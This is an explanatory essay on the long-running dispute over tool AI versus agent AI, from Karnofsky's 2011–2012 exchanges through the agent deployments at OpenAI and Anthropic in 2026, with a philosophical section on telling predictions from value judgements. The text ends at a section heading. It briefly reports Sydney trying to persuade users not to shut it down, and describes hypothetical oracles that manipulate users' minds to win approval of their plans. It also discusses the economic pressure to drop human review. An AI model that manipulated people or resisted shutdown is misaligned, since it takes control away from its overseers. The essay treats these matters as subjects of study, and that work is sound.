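# What Building AI Agents Settles: Predictions, Value Judgements and Disputes Ended by Deployment

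## The dispute over tool AI and agent AI, and what was built

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for advanced artificial intelligence. A tool AI supplies information or plans and leaves the acting to people. An agent AI chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, mostly without a person approving each step. From about 2011, people who worried about the dangers of very capable AI argued over whether developers would build tools or agents, and which they should build. Much of the argument took place in emails and blog posts, years before anyone had a general-purpose system of either kind. Developers have since built agents and deployed them on a large scale, and the argument has mostly stopped.

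Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the contrast between tool AI and agent AI its standard form in 2012. He did so in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes each design as a pair of instructions. Both designs first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results of A and the other actions that scored well, whereas an agent executes A.

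Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. People now use "agent" more loosely than Karnofsky did. Few current agents are programmed to maximise a single explicit parameter. They count as agents because they act without waiting for someone to approve each step.

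### The conversation of 2011

Karnofsky had worked out most of this a year earlier. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought highly of the Singularity Institute, about whether the institute's research was useful. That research was on "Friendly AI", or how to give an AI goals that would stay good for people even if it rewrote its own code. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all to what actually happened. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited version of the call, along with the six weeks of emails that followed.

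Karnofsky asked why a computer that can work out what the world will look like after each possible action shouldn't just report the best action and stop there. He sketched such a program in a few lines of pseudocode and called it the "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For every possible action a, it predicts the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D and scores that outcome. It then reports the action with the highest U(f(a, D)). Only the prediction step f would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky saw nothing in that step that could interfere with the world.

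The prediction step worried Tallinn. He argued that a system able to predict the consequences of anything would have to be a full AGI, so the sketch hid every hard problem inside that one function. He also thought the arrangement unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries the predictor for the best action, carries it out, and repeats. His example was a master program that repeatedly requests the best data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. If several groups owned such systems, each would also face strong pressure to improve its predictions and to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human.

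Karnofsky acknowledged the competitive pressure but did not think it mattered much. He reasoned that the first reckless owner of a Google Maps AGI would probably win outright, and that even a greedy owner would not want to let the system modify itself and act on its own. He agreed that the system would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. But he thought developers were unlikely to give an AGI an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world, because people connect software to something that acts only when they are very confident that doing so is safe. He also considered software that makes suggestions the most useful and the safest kind, so he called the tool design "the right default expectation" for AGI.

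Toward the end, Tallinn tried to reduce Karnofsky's view to three conditions: the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. He understood Karnofsky to believe that, barring some unrelated disaster, there was at least a 99% chance that all three would hold. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position, though it might be close enough for their purposes. He added that there was a very strong possibility that both of them had the whole framework wrong.

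### The objection and the replies of 2012

After the private exchange, Karnofsky complained publicly in his 2012 critique that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing to explain why an AGI would have to be an agent. He thought a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and most of it did. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If programmers could separate those steps in the code, he argued, they could leave out the instruction to execute. The resulting tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and it could even help people solve the problem of Friendly AI.

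Karnofsky responded to objections to his case for tool AI. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process must produce an agent. He rejected both claims and argued that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Another objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of acting. He replied that a tool works with the data it is given and can print a suggestion to collect more. People could later stop reviewing such suggestions, one domain at a time, where experience had shown that following them worked.

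The remaining answer was that people would choose agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of other teams. Karnofsky did not try to refute this, but argued that a programmer who unleashed an agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the sensible precaution was security that stops such people from launching unsafe agents.

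Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, replied within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He gave the proposal a more technical name, a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", and made four points about it.

He first argued that a planning oracle and an agent require much of the same work, though they look different from outside. Both need a predictive model of the world, and the designers of either have to work out how the system identifies "the user" in that model. Building either one safely would take nearly the same people and skills, so switching to tools would not make the institute's research worthless.

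Yudkowsky's second point was that planning oracles have hidden dangers of their own. To "show the user a plan", a program would need to do something like model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The system would then be optimising what happens in a person's head. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system truthfully answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A plan may also be impossible for people to check. For example, the system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer when nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as promised.

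He also objected to the pseudocode, because no real planner can run through all possible actions. Anyone can work out what a given series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but it took researchers some 30 years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beats people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write new code, which is far more than scoring items on a list.

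Yudkowsky's third point was that the tool idea was not obvious. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, all founding figures in AI, had not hit on it as the answer, so the institute's silence was not a sign of negligence. He also disputed that most software advises people. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People see the software that consults them, but human advice is usually too slow or adds too little to be worth waiting for. Last, he argued that the choice between designs should be left to specialists who could say precisely what a human gains by approving a machine's plan. He admitted that he had not got far with that question himself, and he left open whether a planning oracle might prove the best design.

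Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the second half of Karnofsky's definition, the user-friendly summary. A superintelligent plan would consist of thousands of small steps, such as emails to send and commands to type, so people would judge it almost entirely by the machine's description. Armstrong (2012) concluded in *Tools versus agents* that the criteria for a good summary play the role that goals play in an agent, and are just as hard to get right. For example, if the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan that rewires their minds to agree will score very well. He rated a tool as slightly safer than a free agent, but thought an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments.

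### Gwern's case that tools lose to agents

That last remark of Armstrong's became the centre of the best-known later contribution, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016). Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote less about whether tools would be safe than about whether they could remain in use alongside agents. He argued that they could not, for an economic reason and for a second one that he considered more important.

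The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the parts of a process left unchanged limit how much it gains from speeding up the rest. If a human reviewer takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast, which would put it at a severe disadvantage to rivals without an overseer. As the AI gets faster, the human causes a larger share of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing the human.

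Speed is only part of Gwern's case for agents. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. He also thought customers never wanted tools in the first place. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and good directions are a substitute for that. He allowed that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there".

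Gwern's other argument was that a tool could not be as intelligent as an agent, because choosing actions is also a way of learning. A system can direct its own computation by deciding which parts of an input deserve attention, its own training by picking the examples that will teach it most, and its own design by trying different settings. Similarly, statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial needs.

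He added what he called a trivial proof that an agent can match or outperform a tool, since it can always restrict itself to answering questions and can also act where that helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. On this view, a world that relies on tools is a highly unstable equilibrium, since anyone who switches to agents gets a more useful and more intelligent system.

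### What developers built

The first language models to reach a wide public were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, took a question and returned text, and the user decided what to do with it. Developers then put the same kind of model inside a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The loop repeats until the task is done or someone steps in.

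The length of the tasks that such systems can finish has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. In March 2024 models could handle tasks of about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the spring of 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's existing tests could measure.

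The laboratories are among the heaviest users of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) puts agents' work in its research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and those agents can start others. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents succeed alone. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring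 training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Anthropic measured something slightly different, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put this share at 26%, a figure Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Both companies are among the leading adopters, and most workplaces are far below these ratios.

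People still direct agents and intervene in their work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic's economists of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that in a typical session the person made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. But Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. This way of working largely drops the step that Karnofsky's tool reserves for a person, which is looking over the proposed action before anything happens.

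Developers have chosen to build agents, at least for now, although a few researchers still pursue systems that only predict, among them Yoshua Bengio with a programme called Scientist AI. Karnofsky expected tools by default and thought developers unlikely to give an AGI open-ended authority to act, but he also discussed what should follow if some of them did so in a race for power. His statements were narrower than the prediction that no one would build agents, which turned out to be wrong. He also maintained that a tool would be much safer than an agent, a claim about the two designs that would mean the same thing if nobody had built either. Agents are now in daily use, which raises the questions of which of these claims their use can settle and whether it shows that building them was wise.

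## Telling predictions apart from recommendations

Whether the use of agents can settle a claim depends on the kind of claim. People in the dispute over tools and agents made four kinds, sometimes within one paragraph. A predictive claim is about what will happen, such as "developers will build agents". A conditional technical claim is about what a design would do if someone built it, such as "agents will outperform tools". The other two kinds are normative. An evaluative claim is about how good or bad something is, such as "agents are too dangerous to be worth it", and a prescriptive claim is about what people should do, such as "do not build agents".

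The wording of a claim is a poor guide to whether it is a prediction or a recommendation. It helps to ask what observations would count against the claim, and whether someone could accept all of them and still disagree without making a logical mistake or using words oddly. If someone could, the argument is at least partly about values; otherwise, evidence can in principle end it.

### What would count against each kind

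"Developers will build agents" is a prediction because it would have been false if an agreed date had passed and nobody had released a system that acts without step-by-step approval. Testing it requires that date and an agreed meaning of "agent". A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* called the creation of agent AI "a certainty along a long enough timeline", but no observation can count against a forecast without a deadline. The commenter's reason, that people never rest until they have achieved whatever they know to be possible, was easier to test. Another reader pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lived fallout, and the commenter admitted to having overgeneralised.

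To test "agents will outperform tools", a researcher could give the same jobs to an agent and to people using a tool with the same underlying model, then compare time, cost and errors. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how to weigh those measures, since an agent might finish sooner but make more expensive mistakes. The results would then settle the claim for jobs of that kind. Its truth doesn't depend on what developers adopt, since companies might use agents because they are fashionable or avoid them because they are banned.

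Evidence is also relevant to the claim that "agents are too dangerous to be worth it", but it can't settle it. Suppose that agents bring a disaster with probability p, that the disaster would be a loss of size L, and that without it they bring benefits of size B. On the simplest accounting, agents are worth building if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. People can use accident records and experiments to revise their estimates of p and to learn what the disaster and the benefits would consist of, but not to determine how many years of faster medical progress would make up for a given risk to everyone alive. Two people could agree on p and on every consequence and still disagree about L and B, or about whether to multiply and compare in this way.

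No observation can directly contradict a recommendation. Developers who build agents do not refute the advice against building them. Evidence matters when it supports or weakens the reasons people give for a recommendation. Whether to accept a recommendation also depends on the options available to its audience. A company might agree that the world would be better off without agents and still reject "do not build agents" as advice to itself, because its rivals would build them anyway. A government that could stop all the companies from building agents might accept the same advice.

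### Sorting the exchange

Many statements in the exchange are easy to classify as predictions or recommendations. The examples below come from the 2012 critique, its comments, and the earlier conversation between Karnofsky and Tallinn.

| Statement | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools will not remain mere tools for long (a commenter) | Predictive | What people have built by an agreed date |
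| A trivial extra program would turn a powerful predictor into an agent (Tallinn) | Conditional technical | Attempts to build an agent this way |
| Doing nothing about AGI would be much worse than starting too early (Tallinn) | Evaluative | Evidence about the danger, plus a view on how much caution is worth |
| Security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents (Karnofsky) | Prescriptive | Evidence that such measures work, plus a view on how far to restrict developers |

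Karnofsky's statement that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" expresses an expectation, though it is easily misread as advice to build tools. "Ought" has more than one sense, and Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that philosophers should, if they could, give up only its "moral sense". Someone who says that the train ought to be here by now is also expressing an expectation. Karnofsky had earlier put the same point to Tallinn as one about what to expect.

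Part of Karnofsky's case was that software that makes suggestions is the most useful and the safest kind. That reason contains value judgements, but he used them as evidence about behaviour, since people tend to build what they find useful and safe. The forecast therefore depends on what developers value, whether or not they are right to value it. If it failed, it may still have been reasonable when he made it, just as a dry day does not show that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a 70% chance.

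In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky set aside whether a planning oracle would be "the best solution in the end" and disputed only how obvious the idea was to other people. He called that point "empirically verifiable" and listed what various thinkers had taken to be the obvious answer to the dangers of AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's answer was to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's was to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. The leading AI textbook covered the risks in three and a half pages without offering tool AI as an obvious solution.

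A reader objected that two well-known figures, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, considered tool AI the most likely approach. That would be evidence for Karnofsky's forecast, but it is less relevant to Yudkowsky's point, because people can expect a design without thinking of it as a safety measure. Yudkowsky could also have been wrong about what researchers found obvious but right that planning oracles have hidden dangers.

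Karnofsky also saw that his recommendation could hold even if his prediction failed. He wrote that the argument that people would build agents in a race for power, "even if accepted", had very different implications from the Singularity Institute's view. At the end of the 2011 emails, he had attributed his disagreement with Tallinn less to computer science than to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use AI. Tallinn thought they had found a more concrete disagreement, about how probable the Google Maps scenario was.

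Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this, as he explained in 2016 in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and now thought that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also come to think that people would find it extremely hard to see how such systems reach their answers. Both are technical claims that he had earlier considered possible but unlikely, and he could accept them without thinking better of agents. He did not conclude that the tool approach had no potential, only that there was a greater risk of it proving infeasible.

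### Drexler's report, which describes a trend and recommends it

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is harder to classify as a prediction or a recommendation. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that people should picture advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a task, such as translating text, designing a circuit or developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything that a general-purpose agent could do. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress would not depend on them.

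In one section of the report, Drexler says explicitly that this model both describes the future of AI and prescribes a strategy for avoiding danger. He argues that AI development already produces services and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent systems. Developers who follow it can avoid the classic dangers of a single agent that modifies itself, partly because they can set some services to criticise or compete with others. He therefore recommends that developers keep to the pattern deliberately. Drexler calls the match between trend and advice "fortunate", since people will adopt a safety strategy more readily if it doesn't slow AI development.

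The test separates these steps. A survey of AI in 2019 could have contradicted the description, and later developments can contradict the prediction. Drexler also makes conditional technical claims, for example that general-purpose agents would be harder to build than services. His advice to keep to the pattern is a recommendation. If developers turned to general-purpose agents instead, he would lose one reason for that advice, that staying on a current course is easy. His safety argument would be unaffected, and the advice might even become more urgent, since recommending a trend only makes sense if people might abandon it. Drexler also doesn't treat the trend as safe in itself, and warns that advanced services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

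The prediction is also difficult to check, because Drexler's model allows for agents that do limited jobs. A coding agent that completes an assigned task and stops fits his model at least as well as it fits the older picture of an AGI with its own goals. Anyone scoring the prediction first has to decide which of today's systems count as services.

### Hume's law and Prior's counterexample

The trend can't support the advice by itself. David Hume raised the general problem in 1739, when he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then suddenly start writing about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. Philosophers call the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion "Hume's law". According to this law, "developers built agents" does not entail "developers ought to have built agents", so an argument from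 the first to the second needs another premise about what is good or wise.

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, attacked the law using ordinary logic. He started from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If this conclusion counts as normative, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it counts as descriptive, he can combine it with another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so he has again derived an "ought" from an "is".

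The usual repair to Hume's law starts from the observation that the moral half of Prior's first conclusion doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of the philosopher Gillian Russell's book of that name, explains that one can replace it with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument remains valid. In the second argument, if one changes the same words in the premise alone, the conclusion about shooting no longer follows, so that argument already had a moral premise. Under a narrower form of Hume's law, descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless its normative part can be replaced in this way without making the argument invalid.

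Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, makes the idea exact. Her models contain a set W of possible worlds, including the actual one, and a subset S of "superb" worlds, which represent how things ought to be. "It ought to be that q", or O*q*, is true if q holds in every world in S. A sentence is normative if a change in S alone can turn it from true to false. True descriptive premises stay true however S changes, so they do not entail a conclusion that some change in S would make false. The exceptions are arguments where, if the premises are true, no choice of S makes the conclusion false. Prior's first argument is one of these exceptions, and the premises of his second are jointly normative.

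The case of agents can be modelled with two worlds: the actual world, where developers build agents, and another where they do not. "Developers ought to build agents" is true if S contains only the actual world and false if S contains only the other. Developers actually built agents whichever world S contains, so the fact that they did cannot entail that they ought to have.

Another exception matters for claims that agents were inevitable. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if this is right, "she cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to do it", which looks like a step from a fact to a norm. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, went further and called Hume's law false, arguing that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell accepts inferences of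 this kind and fits them into her exception. Something that happens in no possible world also happens in no superb world, whichever worlds count as superb.

So if nobody could have prevented the building of agents, nobody ought to have prevented it. But the fact that developers built agents does not show that prevention was impossible, because a premise about how things are does not normally entail a conclusion about how they must be. Russell proves this with the same method she uses for Hume's law.

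The same method also applies to inferences from the past to the future, and Pigden draws a further lesson from this. "Developers have built agents" does not entail "developers will go on building agents", yet nobody concludes that statements about the future are neither true nor false. Hume's law gives no better reason to think that value judgements are neither true nor false. If two people accept all the same observations but disagree about whether agents are worth the risk, one of them may be mistaken.

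### Advice with a factual half

Much practical advice has the form "if you want X, build Y". This is an instrumental "ought", and it combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim is that Y will bring about X, or do so better than the alternatives, and evidence can show it to be false. The value judgement is that X is worth what it takes to get it. The philosopher R. M. Hare describes the factual part of a decision in *The Language of Morals*. An employer deciding whether to dismiss a clerk has to compare the effects of dismissing him with the effects of keeping him, and then choose between those two sets of effects.

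Karnofsky's case for tools was largely instrumental, since he recommended them partly as a means to Friendly AI. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, he gave more detail using the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy and adjust the program until the result looked safe and desirable, then carry out the policy by other means. Once they had repeated this often enough to trust the results, they could automate more of it. Karnofsky preferred this to working out a theory of Friendliness in advance, because developers could learn from experiments.

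Yudkowsky answered with technical objections, which are right or wrong as a matter of mathematics and engineering. AIXI combines the predictions of a vast number of programs, and its users would not know what the inner workings of those programs represented. The formula also scores only what comes in through the system's senses, and nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world. Printing a readable and useful policy would therefore be an unsolved problem, even before anyone checked whether the policy was safe. Both men wanted AGI to turn out well for people, so they could argue about the means without first settling a question of value.

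### Putnam's objection

This sorting assumes that people can tell the factual part of a claim from the rest. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the two are often entangled in a single word. His best-known example is "cruel". A historian can use it to describe a ruler and explain why people rebelled, but a parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, without having to add that cruelty is bad. Hare and others had proposed splitting such words into a description and an attitude. Putnam replied that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causing great suffering" doesn't mean the same thing, because surgeons caused great suffering before there were anaesthetics and were not usually cruel. He added that scientists also rely on values, for example when they prefer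 a simple or coherent theory.

This is a serious problem for the test, because the dispute over tools and agents is full of such words. Calling a system "safe" involves a judgement about which risks people should accept. A "useful" system serves somebody's purposes, and people may disagree about whose purposes count. Even a clearly technical claim such as "agents will outperform tools" depends on a choice of what to measure.

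Putnam denied that every judgement is either wholly factual or wholly evaluative, but he did not deny that people can distinguish facts from values for a particular purpose, which is all the test requires. Suppose two people agree that a coding agent wrongly deletes a file once in every 10,000 tasks and that restoring the file takes an hour, but only one of them calls the agent safe. They agree about what they observed and disagree about how much of it to tolerate, and they can say so without using the word "safe". The factual and evaluative parts of "safe" may be easier to separate than those of "cruel".

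A third person might complain that counting deleted files leaves out something more important, such as programmers losing the skill to notice the agent's mistakes. That complaint rests on a value judgement about which harms deserve attention, but it also gives the others something new to measure. People may never fully separate what they observed from what they value in a claim like "agents are safe", but they can separate the two enough to find out whether they disagree about what happened.

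Putnam's argument and Hume's law are also compatible. "Agents are unsafe, so nobody should build them" does not derive an "ought" from a bare "is", because the premise already contains a value judgement in the word "unsafe". Pigden makes the more general point that Hume's law does not imply a sharp split between facts and values, so people who dislike such a split need not attack the law.

Karnofsky's claim that a tool AGI would be "far more safe" than an agent can be divided in the same way. Researchers could count how often people reject harmful plans that a tool shows them, and how often an agent carries out a plan that a reviewer would have rejected. They could agree on these counts and still disagree about how much delay people should accept to catch those plans.

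## Which predictions the spread of agents has falsified

The spread of agents counts against a prediction only if the prediction implied that agents were unlikely to spread. "No one will build agents" is refuted by a single clear example, such as an OpenAI agent that finishes a three-hour research task without help. Few people in the dispute had made a prediction that strong. Karnofsky himself had mentioned IBM's Watson, which ran in an "agent mode" when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

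The prediction "Tools will be the default" is harder to score, because it could be true even if some agents existed. Scoring it requires a date, a measure of what counts as the default and a definition of an agent. At the end of 2022 the best-known general-purpose system was ChatGPT, which only answered questions, so the prediction would have looked right for that date. By August 2026 agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing about three workdays' worth of work for every workday a person did.

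Whether tools or agents are the default can depend on the measure. Suppose that 90 people in an office of 100 each question a chatbot for ten minutes a day, while the other ten each leave an agent running for eight hours. Tools are the default for 90% of users, but agents account for 80 of the 95 hours of machine work, or 84%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A forecaster could use this scale to predict, for example, that by the end of 2026 most of the hours AI systems work at large companies will be at the top two levels, which people could check without agreeing on what an agent is.

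Karnofsky predicted how AGI would work, and people still disagree about whether anyone has built AGI. On a strict reading, his prediction is therefore still open, although developers now run the systems closest to AGI as agents.

The prediction that tools would come first has proved more accurate, since ChatGPT reached a wide public before any general-purpose agent worked reliably. But the lead was short. AutoGPT, a program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 set itself tasks and attempt them, appeared in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4.

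### The 2023 thread

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted just over a week after AutoGPT's release, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern had turned out. West asked partly because people on Twitter were arguing that Yudkowsky's past errors made him untrustworthy, and partly to learn whether safety plans that rely on tool-like AI were promising.

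The readers reached very different verdicts from the same record. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought it "pretty clear" that development was heading by default toward the agentic AGI that Yudkowsky's institute had worried about. JP Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison, who had expected such general ability to require agency. Addison was tempted to call the dispute a draw, but on rereading Karnofsky found a narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, and thought it fitted the world of 2023.

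Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed that the models were so lacking in agency. He argued that they had learned to predict people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to shut it down. Addison answered that the models were agentic compared with a rock, but less agentic than one would expect of an AI that could pass the American law school admission test. Testers at ARC Evals, which later became METR, had needed to coax GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary initiative.

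A reader, RobertM, considered the distinction "basically confused". In RobertM's view, the danger comes from a system's ability to make plans that steer the future precisely, and it matters little whether the system or a person carries them out. RobertM was unsure how to evaluate the predictions but thought progress so far supported this view.

They disagreed partly because they were judging different things. Kokotajlo judged where development was going, Addison what the models of April 2023 did, and RobertM whether the distinction mattered for safety. On LessWrong, where *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* also appeared, one reader judged both the present and the direction of development. This reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was "winning out in the end" because people were turning the new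 models into agents as fast as possible. Events since then have supported that reader and Kokotajlo. They can't settle RobertM's objection, which is about what makes a system dangerous and doesn't depend on whether people adopted agents.

### A five-year test with one exception

Kokotajlo also said he would have been "very wrong" if, in five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions with humans out of the loop and unable to learn as they went along. This would count only if people coordinating to slow progress toward agentic AGI had played no part in it.

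The five years end in April 2028, but agents already take long series of actions unaided, so he will lose only if that ability disappears. The test was lenient because he could lose only if every condition held. Systems that could act for hours would have been enough to keep him from losing, even if they never learned from the experience.

The proviso makes the forecast conditional. Kokotajlo had claimed that people would have to coordinate to avoid building agents. If governments had banned agents in 2025 and developers had obeyed, the absence of agents in 2028 would have been consistent with his claim and should not count as a miss. He gave a high value to P(agents | no coordination), and a world in which people coordinate does not test that probability.

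An exception like this is fair only if nobody can stretch it afterwards. Kokotajlo didn't define "coordination", so if agents had failed to appear, a stubborn forecaster could have found some company that postponed a release and called that coordination. A stricter test would list the events that cancel the forecast, such as a law or signed agreement that stops the leading developers from releasing agents, and someone else would decide whether they had occurred. Under this test, he would still have been wrong if agents had remained rare because they were unreliable or because customers disliked them.

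### Whether agents owe their ability to acting

Gwern predicted that people would adopt agents. He also thought that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its actions can choose what to learn from. This second, conditional technical claim needs evidence other than adoption.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued against it in 2023. His reasoning concerned where a model's intelligence comes from. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge, fixed collection, and developers can correct it trillions of times because the text already exists. A system that had to act and wait for a reward before each correction could never receive as many. Barak accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

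Barak called the pretrained predictor an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that it took 99.9% of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5, and that the rest went into an "adapter" that turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. An agent that traded stocks with GPT-4 would combine the same kind of predictor with a different adapter. If intelligence grows with the computation developers invest, as Barak assumed, most of the agent's intelligence comes from the predictor, which doesn't act.

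The two positions are closer than they look. Gwern conceded in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he considered it the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He also came to doubt that prediction and agency were so separate, because GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, was surprisingly good at imitating agents.

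Developers still make agents in roughly the order Barak described. They pretrain a model on fixed data, train it further by reinforcement learning, and then run it in a loop. But the adapter is no longer always light. The AI company xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, so the 99.9% figure does not hold for every leading system.

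The share of computation spent on one kind of training also doesn't show how much it contributed to a model's ability. Suppose a pretrained model completes 5% of a set of tasks, the same model completes 45% after training as an agent, and a network with only the agent training completes none. Leaving out the agent training loses 40 percentage points, and leaving out the pretraining loses all 45. These losses add up to 85 points, more than the finished system scored, because the two kinds of training depend on each other. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

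Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Better pretraining could explain the gain, but so could better training in how to act, or better software around the model. To find out, researchers would need models with the same pretraining and different amounts of agent training. They could then have each model advise a person on some tasks and act alone on others.

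Gwern expected agents to get ahead partly by choosing training data and designing networks. His claim has gained some support, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now do a growing share of AI research, though people still often step in on the longer tasks. So far Barak's account has held up well as a description of how developers begin to make a capable model, and Gwern's as a description of what they do with it next, but neither has been shown right about where most of the intelligence comes from.

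### The forecast about armed drones

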